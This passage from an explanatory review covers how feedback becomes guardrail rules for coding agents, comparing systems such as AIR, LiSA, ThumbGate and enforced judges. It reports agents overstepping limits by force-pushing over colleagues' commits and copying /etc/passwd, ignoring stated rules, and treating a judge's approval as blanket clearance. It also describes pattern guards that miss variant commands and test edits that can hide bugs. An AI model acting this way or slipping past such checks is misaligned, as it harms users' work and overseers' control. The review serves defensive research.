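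The same guard also made both kinds of mistake. It blocked a harmless documentation edit because a commit message or search string quoted a forbidden command, and did so again weeks later. Its rule against `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work, required `reset` to come immediately after `git`. The rule therefore missed `git -C <path> reset --hard`, which runs the same command in another folder.

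A more careful program could fix these two mistakes by splitting a command into its parts before comparing them with the rule. But other failures can't be recognised from the command alone. For example, an edit to a test looks much the same whether the agent is correcting a faulty test or hiding a bug.

*Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, reports a related limit. It tested LivePlan, a monitor that matches an agent's sequence of actions against predefined rules, with an agent working on 300 programming tasks. The agent failed 152 tasks, and 35 of those failures triggered no rule. Two experts studied the 35 and found that the agent had changed the wrong code, changed the right code incorrectly, or fixed only part of the problem. The experiment shows that an agent can fail a task while every individual step looks normal. It doesn't measure how often patterns miss a harmful command,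 because the failures didn't involve dangerous actions.

A model can interpret a phrase such as "a branch that other people use", but it is slower and less predictable than a fixed program, so designers differ about how much to leave to it. Zhou and colleagues use fixed programs only for directly computable rules that apply everywhere and have no conditions or exceptions. "Never force-push, except to my own branches" would need a model because it contains an exception. The invoice-processing system in *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses no model to decide whether a rule matches. Each rule combines conditions built from 21 operators, such as equality, numeric comparison and membership of a list, and every condition must hold. This suits invoices, which arrive as named fields such as supplier and amount, better than shell commands, which are less structured.

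### Rules that an agent writes after an incident

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), short for "agent incident response", has the agent write the rule itself directly after an accident, without waiting for a thumbs-down. Detection rules written in advance describe kinds of accident and how to clean up after them. After each step, the agent checks whether one of these accidents has just happened. If so, it limits the damage, restores what it can and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar actions in future. Writing this rule took the coding agent 49 seconds on average.

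The blocking rule always has three parts. A *trigger* names the tool to watch, a *check* describes in ordinary English what to look for in the agent's plan, and *block* cancels the action if the plan fits the description.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a tidy project folder and a report on the system's configuration. While gathering information, the agent copies `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts, into a temporary folder in the project. The resulting rule has the Python tool as its trigger and "plan suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders" as its check. For the lost commits, the trigger could be the shell tool and the check "plan suggests overwriting a shared branch".

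This form has no separate place for exceptions or alternatives, so any exception has to fit into the check. Xiao and colleagues point out that their example rule still lets the agent copy ordinary project files. But the rule would also block copying a harmless configuration template out of a system directory, and it would miss a private key copied from the user's home folder. Both errors occur because the rule the agent wrote depends on where the file was stored, when the danger came from the file being sensitive.

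The agent also had more information than a thumbs-down would give it. It received its own plan, the tool call, the state of the environment, and the detection rule that had identified the accident. In this case, that rule already stated that a sensitive file was now in an unprotected directory. With only a thumbs-down, the agent would have had to guess that as well.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model could write the detection rules. They gave GPT-5 a description of the agent and its tools, three rules written by developers, and examples of risky tasks, then used the rules it wrote without correcting them. These rules detected about 85% of accidents involving the coding agent, 96% in a simulated household and 89% in web browsing.

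Some of the rules had the wrong scope. One check read "put metal fork in microwave", which could miss other hazardous objects, such as a steel spoon. Another read "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which doesn't identify a particular dangerous action and makes false positives more likely. It might well flag putting a potato in the microwave, the safe task that the household benchmark pairs with the fork.

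The microwave examples are detection rules, whereas the blocking rules come after an accident. The same mistakes seem likely in both, because both depend on a model describing a danger in a sentence. It is unknown how often these mistakes lead to false positives. Xiao and colleagues counted false positives only for developer-written rules. They conclude that people need to validate and correct model-written rules.

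An agent can also use a later accident to correct an earlier rule. When the researchers ran the same tasks in several rounds, the agent could refine an existing blocking rule instead of adding another. The coding agent ended up with nine rules for 100 tasks.

### Deciding whether a correction should last

The methods described so far use every failure or accident they process as material for a rule, but in ordinary use many failures don't warrant one. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 agent failures and had a policy of writing down a lesson whenever a mistake might plausibly recur. Even so, 57 of the failures led only to a repair of the affected document or record, while 23 led to a written rule and 38 to a check or other code.

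Zhou and colleagues built a learner that makes this decision from the user's words. It also decides where a rule applies and whether it changes an older one:

1. A model looks at the user's new message alone and decides whether it might contain a correction. In doubt, it assumes that it does.
2. If so, the model reads the recent conversation to find out what words such as "that" refer to. The conversation can clarify the correction but cannot add requirements of its own.
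3. The model writes down what the user rejected, what remains acceptable and what lasting requirement might follow, and supports each point with exact quotations.
4. A separate step compares this interpretation with the user's original words and with the existing rules. It can then keep, revise, replace, split or add a rule, or it can defer or reject the correction.
5. If a reference is still unclear, the system looks up as many as five excerpts from the same session and tries once more. If it still can't tell what the user wants or where, it creates no rule.

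In the paper's examples, a few words determine whether the learner stores an instruction. It should not store "For this refactor only, add no dependencies", because the instruction is temporary. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a project rule without a second complaint. Similarly, if a user who prefers concise answers asks the agent to "be detailed this time", the stored preference stays the same, but "From now on, be more detailed" changes it.

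If a user responded to the force-push with "never force-push to main in this repository", the learner would create a project-level rule. A rule from "Don't push until I've looked at it" should lapse when the task is finished. The complaint in ThumbGate's guide, "force-pushed to main, lost commits", is harder to classify because it mentions neither a period nor a project, so the learner might not make a rule from it. A thumbs-down without any words would give the learner nothing to quote, and so no basis for a rule. Not making rules in these cases avoids rules that nobody asked for, but the agent could then repeat the force-push.

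When a complaint doesn't make clear how widely a rule should apply, limiting the rule to one project is a sensible default. If the rule is too broad, it interferes with legitimate work only in that project. But the agent may make the same mistake in another project, and the user will then have to complain again.

Users also change their minds or add detail. Suppose Zhou and colleagues' learner has stored "never force-push", and the developer later writes "you can force-push my own branches". The learner would attach the exception to the existing rule, whereas a memory that simply collected corrections would contain two contradictory entries. The learner removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it.

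They used 192 instructions to test how the learner decides whether to store a correction. They took 24 recurring behaviours from records of real corrections and phrased each in eight ways. The learner rejected all 48 instructions that applied only to the current task, and deferred all 24 that described a lasting habit without making clear what should trigger it. It accepted 113 of the 120 that it should have stored. Two independent judges agreed that the extracted rule preserved the user's meaning in 105 of the 120.

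These are good results, but the researchers chose each wording to make one answer correct, and real complaints are often less clear. The results also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the learner deferred only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions, so it guessed more often.

Updating an older rule was somewhat harder. In 16 cases from the real correction logs of three users, the learner chose the right kind of change 15 times, but only 13 times did it also apply that change to the right rule. Most errors occurred when several stored rules were similar. As the number of stored rules grew from 2 to 497, the learner still chose the right kind of change in 13 to 15 cases, though 16 cases are too few to reveal a small decline.

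### Testing a rule on past cases before it acts

The user's words can't show which legitimate actions a rule would have stopped last month, but a log of past actions can. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues use earlier cases in this way. An expert in the business, who need not be a programmer, reviews an invoice decision and explains in ordinary language what is wrong with it. A model turns the explanation into a candidate rule, and a program puts the candidate through a cycle of tests:

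1. It checks that the rule has the correct format.
2. It applies the rule to the case that the expert objected to. If the rule doesn't match, the model broadens it.
3. It applies the rule to a sample of other past cases. If the rule matches any that it shouldn't, the model narrows it, for example by adding the supplier's name or a range of amounts.

The cycle runs up to three times. If unintended matches remain after that, the expert sees a warning. The model cannot skip a test, because the cycle is written into the program's code, not into a prompt. No rule takes effect until the expert has approved it. The system then checks the rule for conflicts with existing ones, backs up the old set, and records who approved the change and which case prompted it.

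These rules correct an agent's finished output and do not block tool calls, but the same test would work for a check that runs before an action. Suppose the past month's log contains ten force-pushes, eight of which tidied private branches. Testing "never force-push" against that log would show that the rule blocks those eight, before it interrupts anyone. The model could then limit the rule to shared branches and run the test again.

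The test can pass an overly broad rule if the sample contains no legitimate actions that the rule would block. For example, if nobody force-pushed to tidy a private branch during that month, "never force-push" would match only the original accident and would pass.

Treating every other match as a mistake can make a rule too narrow. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues define a "collateral" match as any other case that the rule matches, but some of those cases may contain the same error, unnoticed. Suppose the log includes an earlier push that erased commits without anyone complaining. The program could prompt the model to narrow the rule until it no longer matches that push, and the easiest way might be to add the repository's name, just as the invoice system adds a supplier's name. The rule would then be overfitted but still pass every test. An expert who reviewed the matches could prevent this,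 and the system lets the expert request revisions.

The cycle can establish only that the rule matches the case that prompted it and, if no warning appears, that it matches none of the other sampled cases it was meant to avoid. This is weaker than the paper's claim that the cycle guarantees correct rules. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues published a working version for invoices with a set of software tests, but no measurements of how well the rules perform.

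Human approval is the last safeguard in several of these designs, but it can miss faulty rules. In the system that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied, the owner had to explicitly approve every change to a rule or check, yet the guard with the faulty patterns still went into use. Someone reading a regular expression can't easily think of every command that it will match or miss. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends requiring both human approval and a test that earlier behaviour still works.

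Reviewing a rule is much easier when the reviewer also sees a list of the past commands it would have blocked. Reviewers also approve rules less often than they approve individual commands, so they may pay closer attention, though none of these studies measured this. For critical systems, Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues suggest a second approval from an administrator or senior manager, since anyone who can add rules can change what the agent does for everyone else.

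## How much evidence a rule needs before it acts

A sensibly worded rule may rest on a single complaint, made in a hurry or about the wrong step. Enforcing the rule at once can block legitimate work for months because of one mistaken vote, but the agent may repeat the accident while the system waits for more complaints. Kim and colleagues at Google and Seoul National University propose a system called LiSA (Lifelong Safety Adaptation), which counts the evidence for and against each general rule and uses the rule only when the result passes a threshold.

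### How LiSA learns from a guardrail's mistakes

LiSA starts with a guardrail that stays fixed: a small language model that reads a description of an action and answers "allow" or "refuse". LiSA adds a memory of rules, which the model receives as text together with the case. Kim and colleagues simulate several days of use, and every day follows the same steps:

1. The guardrail decides 50 or 60 cases.
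2. At the end of the day, LiSA receives every case that the guardrail got wrong, with the correct answer. It receives nothing about the other cases.
3. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turns the day's mistakes into at most three general rules, each of which recommends one of the two answers.
4. A program merges rules with similar meanings and rebuilds the memory from all the reports so far.
5. The guardrail uses the new memory the next day.

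One of LiSA's broad rules allows people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as event schedules, as long as they disclose no protected data. A broad rule lets a few reports influence many later cases, including cases unlike any that a user has complained about.

For each new case, LiSA retrieves up to two broad rules with a similar meaning. The model has to decide whether each rule applies before it answers. If LiSA finds no usable rule, the guardrail decides as it would without memory.

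When the program merges similar rules, it keeps the wording of the most typical one and adds up their evidence. It rebuilds the whole memory every day because a new report can show that two older rules overlap or that one of them is too broad.

### Local rules where similar cases need different answers

A broad rule causes errors when similar cases need different answers. Force-pushes are an example, since some erase colleagues' work and others only tidy a private branch. Kim and colleagues use a quantity they call conflict mass to estimate how many errors a more precise rule could avoid:

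conflict mass = Pr(*Z* = *z*) × min{*η*, 1 − *η*}

Here *z* is a group of similar cases that one broad rule covers, and Pr(*Z* = *z*) is that group's share of all cases. *η* is the share of the group that the guardrail should refuse, so 1 − *η* is the share it should allow. The formula takes the smaller of *η* and 1 − *η*.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, including these:

| Group | Cases | Cases to refuse | Conflict mass |
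|---|---|---|---|
| Force-pushes | 20 | 8 | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 |
| Ordinary pushes | 50 | 1 | 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01 |
| Deletions of shared branches | 5 | 5 | 0.05 × 0 = 0 |

If a single rule covers all force-pushes, allowing them produces the fewest errors, which is eight. More precise rules could avoid at most those eight errors, compared with one among the ordinary pushes and none among the deletions, so the force-pushes deserve the most attention. However, the formula gives every error the same weight, so it would select "allow" even if each of the eight pushes destroyed a week of somebody's work.

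LiSA's actual procedure is cruder than the formula. A program groups similar reported cases. If a group contains at least one case to allow and one to refuse, the program writes local rules for it by filling in a fixed template with the details that distinguish the two kinds of case.

In one example, the question is whether someone may mention that a man called Ben attended a lecture. The acceptable cases mostly involved public lectures and interfaith dialogue, and the unacceptable ones mostly involved fringe groups with radical beliefs. That difference could help decide a new case. But the program also recorded that Emily "expressed concern" in one case and Sarah "shared her growing fears" in another, and accidental details like these make a rule overfit.

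A single wrong label can also make a uniform group look mixed, and the program then writes a local rule that recommends the wrong answer. LiSA doesn't test local rules before using them. For each case, it gives the model up to two local rules, with the number of reports on each side, and relies on the model to weigh them. Kim and colleagues argue that a strict test would remove the warnings about exceptions that local rules are meant to provide.

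### The evidence gate

Broad rules have to pass a test that the paper calls confidence gating. Each rule has a count of supports, *s*, and a count of contradictions, *c*. A report supports a rule if its correct answer matches the rule's recommendation, and contradicts it otherwise. Simple accuracy, *s*/(*s* + *c*), would be 100% for a rule with no contradictions, whether it had one support or a hundred, so LiSA needs a measure that accounts for the amount of evidence.

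LiSA treats a rule's reliability, *θ*, as the unknown probability that the rule is right about the next case for which LiSA uses it. Before any reports arrive, LiSA considers every value of *θ* between 0 and 1 equally likely, which is the distribution Beta(1, 1). After *s* reports that support the rule and *c* that contradict it, the distribution becomes Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*), which concentrates around the observed accuracy as the counts grow.

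LiSA then calculates the 5% quantile of this distribution. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the rule's true reliability is above this value. LiSA uses the rule only if the quantile is at least 0.55.

For a rule without contradictions, the quantile has a simple formula. The probability that *θ* lies below some value *x* is *x* to the power *s* + 1. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *x* gives:

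5% quantile = 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1))

| Supports, with no contradictions | 5% quantile | Does LiSA use the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | No |
| 2 | 0.37 | No |
| 3 | 0.47 | No |
| 4 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.76 | Yes |

A rule with no contradictions needs five supports to pass the threshold, though four only narrowly miss it. The requirement rises to seven supports with one contradiction, nine with two, and fifteen with five. LiSA can therefore use a rule that a quarter of the reports contradict if there are about twenty reports.

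The choice of formula affects how long the system waits. Hoeffding's inequality, another common way to calculate a cautious lower limit, accounts for the number of reports but not how one-sided they are. With it, five reports that all support a rule would give a lower limit of only 0.45, and the rule would need eight to pass. Kim and colleagues chose the Beta distribution because it lets the system identify clearly good and clearly bad rules sooner.

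LiSA can also apply different thresholds to rules that allow actions and rules that refuse them. A team worried about lost commits could require more evidence for a rule that permits a force-push than for one that forbids it. The researchers used 0.55 for both and don't claim to have shown that separate thresholds work. In their simulations, the rules that passed often gathered so much evidence that changing the thresholds revealed little.

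### ThumbGate's changing thresholds

Descriptions of ThumbGate, originally called MCP Memory Gateway, differ on how many complaints it needs before it acts. According to its Product Hunt launch page, *MCP Memory Gateway*, three identical failures create a prevention rule and five create a block that "cannot be bypassed". In a later post there, also titled *MCP Memory Gateway*, Ganapolsky promised that one thumbs-down was enough and that every downvote would become a rule and a check.

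Descriptions of ThumbGate differ on how much evidence triggers a block. On the project's blog, ThumbGate (2026) wrote on 10 April that one failure triggers a warning and three confirmed failures of the same pattern trigger a hard block. The guide to ThumbGate gives the threshold for a block as "2-3 occurrences". On the product's landing page, *Stop paying for the same AI mistake twice*, ThumbGate promises a block after a single thumbs-down.

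According to ThumbGate's later, more cautious README, repeated failures "can become" rules that begin as warnings and may later block actions, but the summary doesn't give the number of failures required. These blocks expire when they become stale. Users can also run a command that immediately turns the agent's last mistake into a hard rule. The free tier accepts ten pieces of feedback in total, which would have been enough for two blocks under the launch description.

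LiSA's formula allows a rough comparison of these numbers. One complaint gives a quantile of 0.22, three give 0.47, and five give 0.61, so only the launch description's requirement for a block would pass LiSA's gate. However, LiSA's threshold controls when a model receives a rule as advice, while ThumbGate's controls when a program may stop an action. Stopping an action arguably requires stronger evidence, unless the action is very dangerous.

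The number of failures that occur before a rule acts also depends on which failures count as identical. If `--force` and `-f` are separate patterns, an agent could force-push to main eight times, four with each spelling, before the launch version blocked anything.

No available evidence shows which threshold works best. ThumbGate's *The Numbers* (2026), an operational snapshot that the project generated on 7 May, listed 36 built-in checks, no rules promoted from feedback, and no recorded blocks or warnings. Other people's installations may have promoted rules, but the snapshot doesn't cover them. On its blog, the project says it has low confidence in reliability scores based on fewer than five samples. Those scores apply to categories of action, not single rules, but the April version could evidently block an action on what the project elsewhere considers little evidence.

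### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three existing collections of cases. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ concern whether it is appropriate to share a piece of information, and both include deliberately ambiguous cases. AgentHarm covers harmful behaviour by agents. The privacy simulations lasted ten days with 50 cases a day, and the AgentHarm simulation lasted five days with 60 a day.

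After each day, the researchers tested the guardrail on held-out cases, using 500 for each privacy collection and 116 for AgentHarm. They never split cases based on the same scenario between the daily stream and the held-out set, so a system couldn't raise its score just by memorising scenarios from the stream.

The results are macro-F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score for one answer combines how often that answer was right when given with the share of cases needing it that received it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse", giving them equal weight, so it doesn't show whether the errors are mostly wrongful permissions or wrongful refusals.

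The comparison included the unadapted guardrail and three other ways of learning from the same mistakes. AGrail updates a safety checklist, Synapse retrieves similar past cases, and ReasoningBank converts mistakes into general text rules. These are the average scores on the last day, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail:

| Reported labels | Unadapted guardrail | AGrail | Synapse | ReasoningBank | LiSA |
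|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.962 |
| 10% wrong | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.933 |
| 20% wrong | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.917 |

With correct labels, LiSA raises the score from 0.818 to 0.962. ReasoningBank achieves most of that improvement with general rules alone. LiSA's lead is modest, but it scored highest on all three collections, and did so again with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the guardrail.

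Kim and colleagues compared LiSA with a simplified version of ReasoningBank because the simulation doesn't provide the successful attempts or individual tool calls that the original method can also learn from. The comparison shows how well general rules work without LiSA's additions, but not how well the full ReasoningBank would perform with richer information.

The researchers also removed parts of LiSA to measure their contribution. The last column shows how much the score varied between five runs.

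| Version, with correct labels | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full LiSA | 0.962 | 0.013 |
| Without the evidence gate | 0.959 | 0.025 |
| Without local rules | 0.931 | 0.021 |
| Without either | 0.925 | 0.038 |

Local rules account for nearly all of LiSA's lead over ReasoningBank. When the labels are correct, removing the gate barely changes the average score but makes results vary more between runs. This would be expected if the gate is mainly there to limit the damage from bad reports.

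The quality of the model that writes the rules matters at least as much. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro in that role with Gemini 3 Flash lowered the score to 0.941, and replacing it with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lowered it to 0.915, a larger drop than removing the local rules caused. Kim's group suggests that weaker models write rules that are brittle, vague or too broad. The gate evidently couldn't compensate for this, even though every label was correct.

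### What wrong labels do to the rules

The researchers reversed each reported answer with a probability of 10% or 20% to imitate unreliable users, but left the answers to the held-out cases correct. At 20%, LiSA kept about two thirds of its improvement over the unadapted guardrail, and ReasoningBank kept about one third.

ReasoningBank even fell slightly behind Synapse. A wrong label in Synapse affects only cases similar to the one it belongs to, while ReasoningBank can turn the same label into a general rule that affects many unrelated decisions. Unless something restricts them, general rules spread bad feedback widely as well as good feedback.

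The gate provides that protection in LiSA. With 20% wrong labels and no gate, LiSA scored 0.854, about the same as ReasoningBank, so its local rules gave it no advantage. A gate based on simple accuracy raised the score to 0.883, and one based on the 5% quantile raised it to 0.917. The standard deviations ranged from 0.025 to 0.044 over five runs. This is fairly good evidence for having some kind of gate, but the quantile's lead over simple accuracy isn't much larger than the variation between runs.

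The wrong labels in this experiment also differ from the mistakes that real users make. LiSA receives reports only about the guardrail's errors, and there are only two possible answers, so reversing the correct answer always gives the guardrail's original answer. Suppose the guardrail refuses a harmless push. An accurate report would give the answer "allow", and the reversed report gives "refuse", which matches what the guardrail did. A real user has no reason to send that complaint. A program could find all such reports by comparing the reported answer with the guardrail's, but LiSA does not do this.

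A more realistic mistake is to complain about a correct decision, such as the guardrail stopping a dangerous push. This never happens in the simulation because correct decisions generate no reports.

Random errors are also easier for the gate to handle than a bias that many users share. Suppose ten users report that the guardrail should have allowed a force-push, and all ten are right. If random errors reverse two of their reports, a rule allowing such pushes has eight supports, two contradictions and a quantile of 0.53, so the gate holds it back even though the rule is correct. Now suppose the ten pushes were dangerous, and the users objected because the refusals annoyed them. The rule has ten supports, no contradictions and a quantile of 0.76, so the gate lets it through. Similar complaints would raise the rule's quantile further.

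Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be consistently wrong, delayed or related to one another. Their results support using a gate against scattered errors, but provide no evidence that it protects against shared bias or users who deliberately submit false reports.

### What the counts really measure

The paper also proves a limit on how often a rule that passes the gate can be expected to be wrong. If *τ* is the threshold and *δ* is the level of the quantile, the expected error is at most:

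(1 − *τ*) + *δ*

With a probability of at least 95%, the rule's reliability is 0.55 or more, so its error rate is at most 0.45. In the remaining 5% of cases, the error rate can't exceed 1. The overall error rate is therefore at most 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, which is the error rate of a coin toss when there are only two answers.

This limit is much looser than it needs to be. Under the same assumptions, a rule with five supports and no contradictions has an expected error of one in seven, or about 14%. A higher threshold gives a stronger guarantee but requires much more evidence:

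| Threshold | Supports needed, with no contradictions | Proven limit on expected error | Expected error with that many supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5 | 50% | 14% |
| 0.70 | 8 | 35% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 13 | 25% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 28 | 15% | 3% |

These percentages mean little unless each support is separate evidence for the rule, and in LiSA it often isn't. When the model writes a rule from a day's mistakes, LiSA counts every report from that day with the same answer as a support, whatever the report was about.

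Suppose the guardrail wrongly refuses one force-push to a private branch and four documentation edits on Monday. The model writes a rule that allows force-pushes to private branches. The rule starts with five supports because the correct answer in all five reports is "allow", so it passes the gate on Tuesday even though only one report involved force-pushing.

The same report can also count more than once. The model may write up to three rules from a day's reports, and each receives the full count of reports. If two rules are similar enough to merge, the program adds their counts. This probably explains why the rule about sharing public information had 170 supports and two contradictions. The privacy simulations contain only 500 cases over ten days, so 172 separate reports would mean that the guardrail got about a third of the 500 cases wrong, even though it was supposed to be improving.

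The gate may therefore partly measure whether the guardrail's errors on a given day are all in the same direction. Random wrong labels make a day's reports more mixed, which lowers the quantile for every rule written from them. That could explain some of the gate's success in the noise experiment, although the researchers didn't test it. Counting only the reports that a rule covers would be a simple improvement, but rules would take longer to pass the gate.

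Another weakness is that LiSA receives reports only about errors. Suppose a guardrail correctly refuses thirty force-pushes to shared branches and wrongly refuses five to private ones. The five mistakes produce reports, which a model summarises as the rule "force-pushing is acceptable". Nobody reported the thirty correct refusals, so they don't count against the rule, and it passes with five reports supporting it and none contradicting it.

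Once LiSA uses the rule, a harmful push may get through and someone may report it. That report contradicts the rule and lowers the quantile from 0.61 to 0.48, so LiSA stops using the rule. The gate can thus drop a bad rule quickly, but only after somebody has lost commits. Testing the rule against past decisions, including correct ones, would have revealed the problem earlier. Turning a rule off for randomly chosen cases would also show its effect more directly than counting complaints.

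The simulation also provides plenty of feedback. Every error produces a report the same day, although Kim and colleagues describe the feedback as sparse because correct decisions produce none. A guardrail that makes nine errors a day can collect five supports almost immediately. Real users miss many errors and ignore others. Even if a user complains every time an agent overwrites colleagues' commits, a rule against it would need more than two years to collect five supports if this happens twice a year.

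The researchers present 0.55 as a conservative starting point and advise users to adjust it to the quality of their feedback and the relative harm of each kind of error. They also state that their proofs cover separate parts of LiSA and don't guarantee that the whole system will be safe.

### When waiting costs more than acting

Holding back a weakly supported rule is conservative only in that it leaves the guardrail's behaviour unchanged. If the guardrail allows a dangerous action and a new rule needs five complaints to take effect, five accidents will happen before the action is blocked.

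Standard decision theory gives a way to compare the risks. Let *p* be the probability that a rule is right to stop an action, *H* the harm if the action goes ahead when it shouldn't, and *B* the cost of blocking it wrongly. Blocking is the better choice if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If losing colleagues' commits is 20 times as bad as delaying a legitimate push, blocking is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the rule is right, is above 1/21, or about 5%. Under LiSA's assumptions, a rule with a single support has a two-thirds probability of being right, so the system should block after the first complaint. For a badly worded commit message, a wrongful block might be four times as bad as letting the message through. The probability would then have to exceed 80%, which takes four supports and no contradictions.

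A single threshold for all rules therefore makes little sense. Five supports is too many for some actions and may be too few for others. The calculation still depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, which LiSA's counts may not provide.

Counting complaints is most useful when a model has inferred the rule. If a developer writes "never force-push to main in this repository", four more complaints would add almost nothing, because the developer has already stated the rule and its scope. Zhou and colleagues' learner stores an explicit, lasting correction the first time it is given. A system could enforce the force-push rule immediately in that repository, but wait for more evidence before extending it to other branches or to colleagues who never asked for it.

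## Getting the agent to follow a learned rule

Even a well-supported rule has no effect if the agent ignores it. A system can give the agent the rule as text, ask a model to judge proposed actions or finished results against the rule, or have a program block tool calls that match it.

| Method | What it can cover | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that the agent reads | Anything people can put into words, including exceptions | Space in the context window | Cases where the agent overlooks the rule or puts the task first |
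| A model that judges the action or result | Rules that need interpretation, such as "a branch that other people use" | Extra model calls and some delay | Violations that the model misjudges or lacks the evidence to recognise |
| A program that stops the tool call | Conditions that a program can compute or look up | Little to run, but somebody has to write and maintain it | Anything its author did not describe |

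A literal pattern does not cover every route to the same effect.

Systems can combine these methods, and a check can print a reminder instead of blocking an action. The repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied has written rules, a guard that blocks destructive commands, and a program that runs after file edits and only lists documents that usually need a matching change.

### How much each method achieves

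Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated five past tasks with and without the fix for the original failure, three times each, and also tried two of them on older models. A written rule to give shorter time estimates didn't change Claude Sonnet 4.5's overestimates. But when an older model put a forbidden dash in a letter, a check rejected the draft. This is very little data, but the paper also cites a larger result from ContextCov, a system that raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3% by turning written instructions into executable checks.

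*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tested a program that blocks requests. Coding agents worked with a simulated web service that had forbidden routes, and their usual permission prompts were off. With the blocking program in place, agents tried to use a forbidden route in five of 90 steps, and the program stopped all 11 of these requests. Without the program, and with a neutral text in place of the rules file, such requests reached the service in seven of 45 other runs, though the service refused three of them.

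The blocking program clearly worked, but the experiment can't show whether the written rules did. Three of the five attempts came from agents without the rules file and two from agents with it, which is too few to compare. Because of a scripting error, no agent was tested on the web service with the rules file but without the blocking program.

The rules file also contained an unexpected conflict. One line told agents to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request, and another told them to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents did only what the task asked. Codex CLI added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The tests reflected the author's reading of the two lines, and each agent ran each task only once. Still, a growing collection of learned rules could easily contain similar conflicts.

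*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested how reliably models can judge the actions of agents that operate ordinary desktop software. Each model saw the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and classified the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best model was right in 79.9% of 324 cases.

The same judge helped much less during complete tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan prepared 45 tasks with harmless instructions, each with a tempting unsafe shortcut and a safe way to finish. Without the judge, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the judge, it still completed 28 safely, and unsafe completions fell only to 15. The judge was considerably less accurate on actions from these tasks than on the other cases. It also had to apply a general definition of "unsafe", whereas a judge checking a learned rule can answer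 a narrower question, such as whether a push would remove colleagues' commits.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared optional advice with enforced checks. Their judge predicts the consequences of an action before it runs. With optional advice, the agent decides whether to consult the judge and what to do with the answer. With enforced checks, the judge examines every eligible action, and the system blocks those it considers too risky. The judge's rules came from the test tasks, not from user feedback. These are the results for digital office work, on scales from 0 to 100:

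| Agent's model | Safety without judge | Safety with advice | Safety with enforced checks | Completion without judge | Completion with enforced checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Enforced checks improved safety for all four models, while advice made two of them slightly less safe. Agents consulted the judge in only 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but rarely from unsafe to safe. Some also treated a favourable forecast as approval. In one case, the judge found no risk in a compliance report, the agent filed it, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule. An agent whose push passes a check for lost commits might similarly conclude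 the push is safe in every other respect.

Enforcement didn't show the same advantage in simulated household tasks, where it raised the share of tasks completed safely for one model and lowered it for three. It also increased average token use in the office tasks from about 135,000 to 850,000 per task, because the judge had to reread the history and the agent had to revise blocked proposals.

Simpler checks can also work better than written instructions. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, tested checks for invalid arguments in tool calls, necessary tools the agent had skipped, and redundant calls. For all six models, these checks gave better overall results than safety instructions in the prompt, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. They corrected 19.9% of failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. But most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the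 agent frameworks in the benchmark, and they designed the checks for common failures they had observed there. Rules learned from a few complaints are unlikely to fit later tasks as closely.

### A test with one user's corrections

Zhou and colleagues measured how often agents follow corrections already available to them. Unlike their main experiments, this test used real corrections, taken from 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. In these transcripts, they found 142 cases where they could match a correction with the behaviour that had violated it.

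The researchers set aside 19 cases as test tasks. Each represented a recurring complaint, differed from the other test tasks, and made sense without the original conversation. They removed the user's preference from each task and wrote 29 checks to see whether the agent still followed it. The memories and rules came only from the other 123 cases.

Each method records the complaint "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping" differently. Mem0, a general memory system, stores the user's preference for a clean-up before the agent finishes. A text rule is an instruction to remove temporary files before stopping. The version with a check adds that the rule applies to tasks that may create files, and that the checker should look for leftover files in the final workspace.

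Averaged over six models, the agents followed these shares of the applicable preferences:

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

Text rules helped considerably, but the agents still violated almost half of the preferences. Some agents acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, but then did not follow it. Others recognised the preference but put finishing the task first. Including only the relevant rules made no clear difference, since one percentage point is about two of the 174 judgments (29 checks for each of six models).

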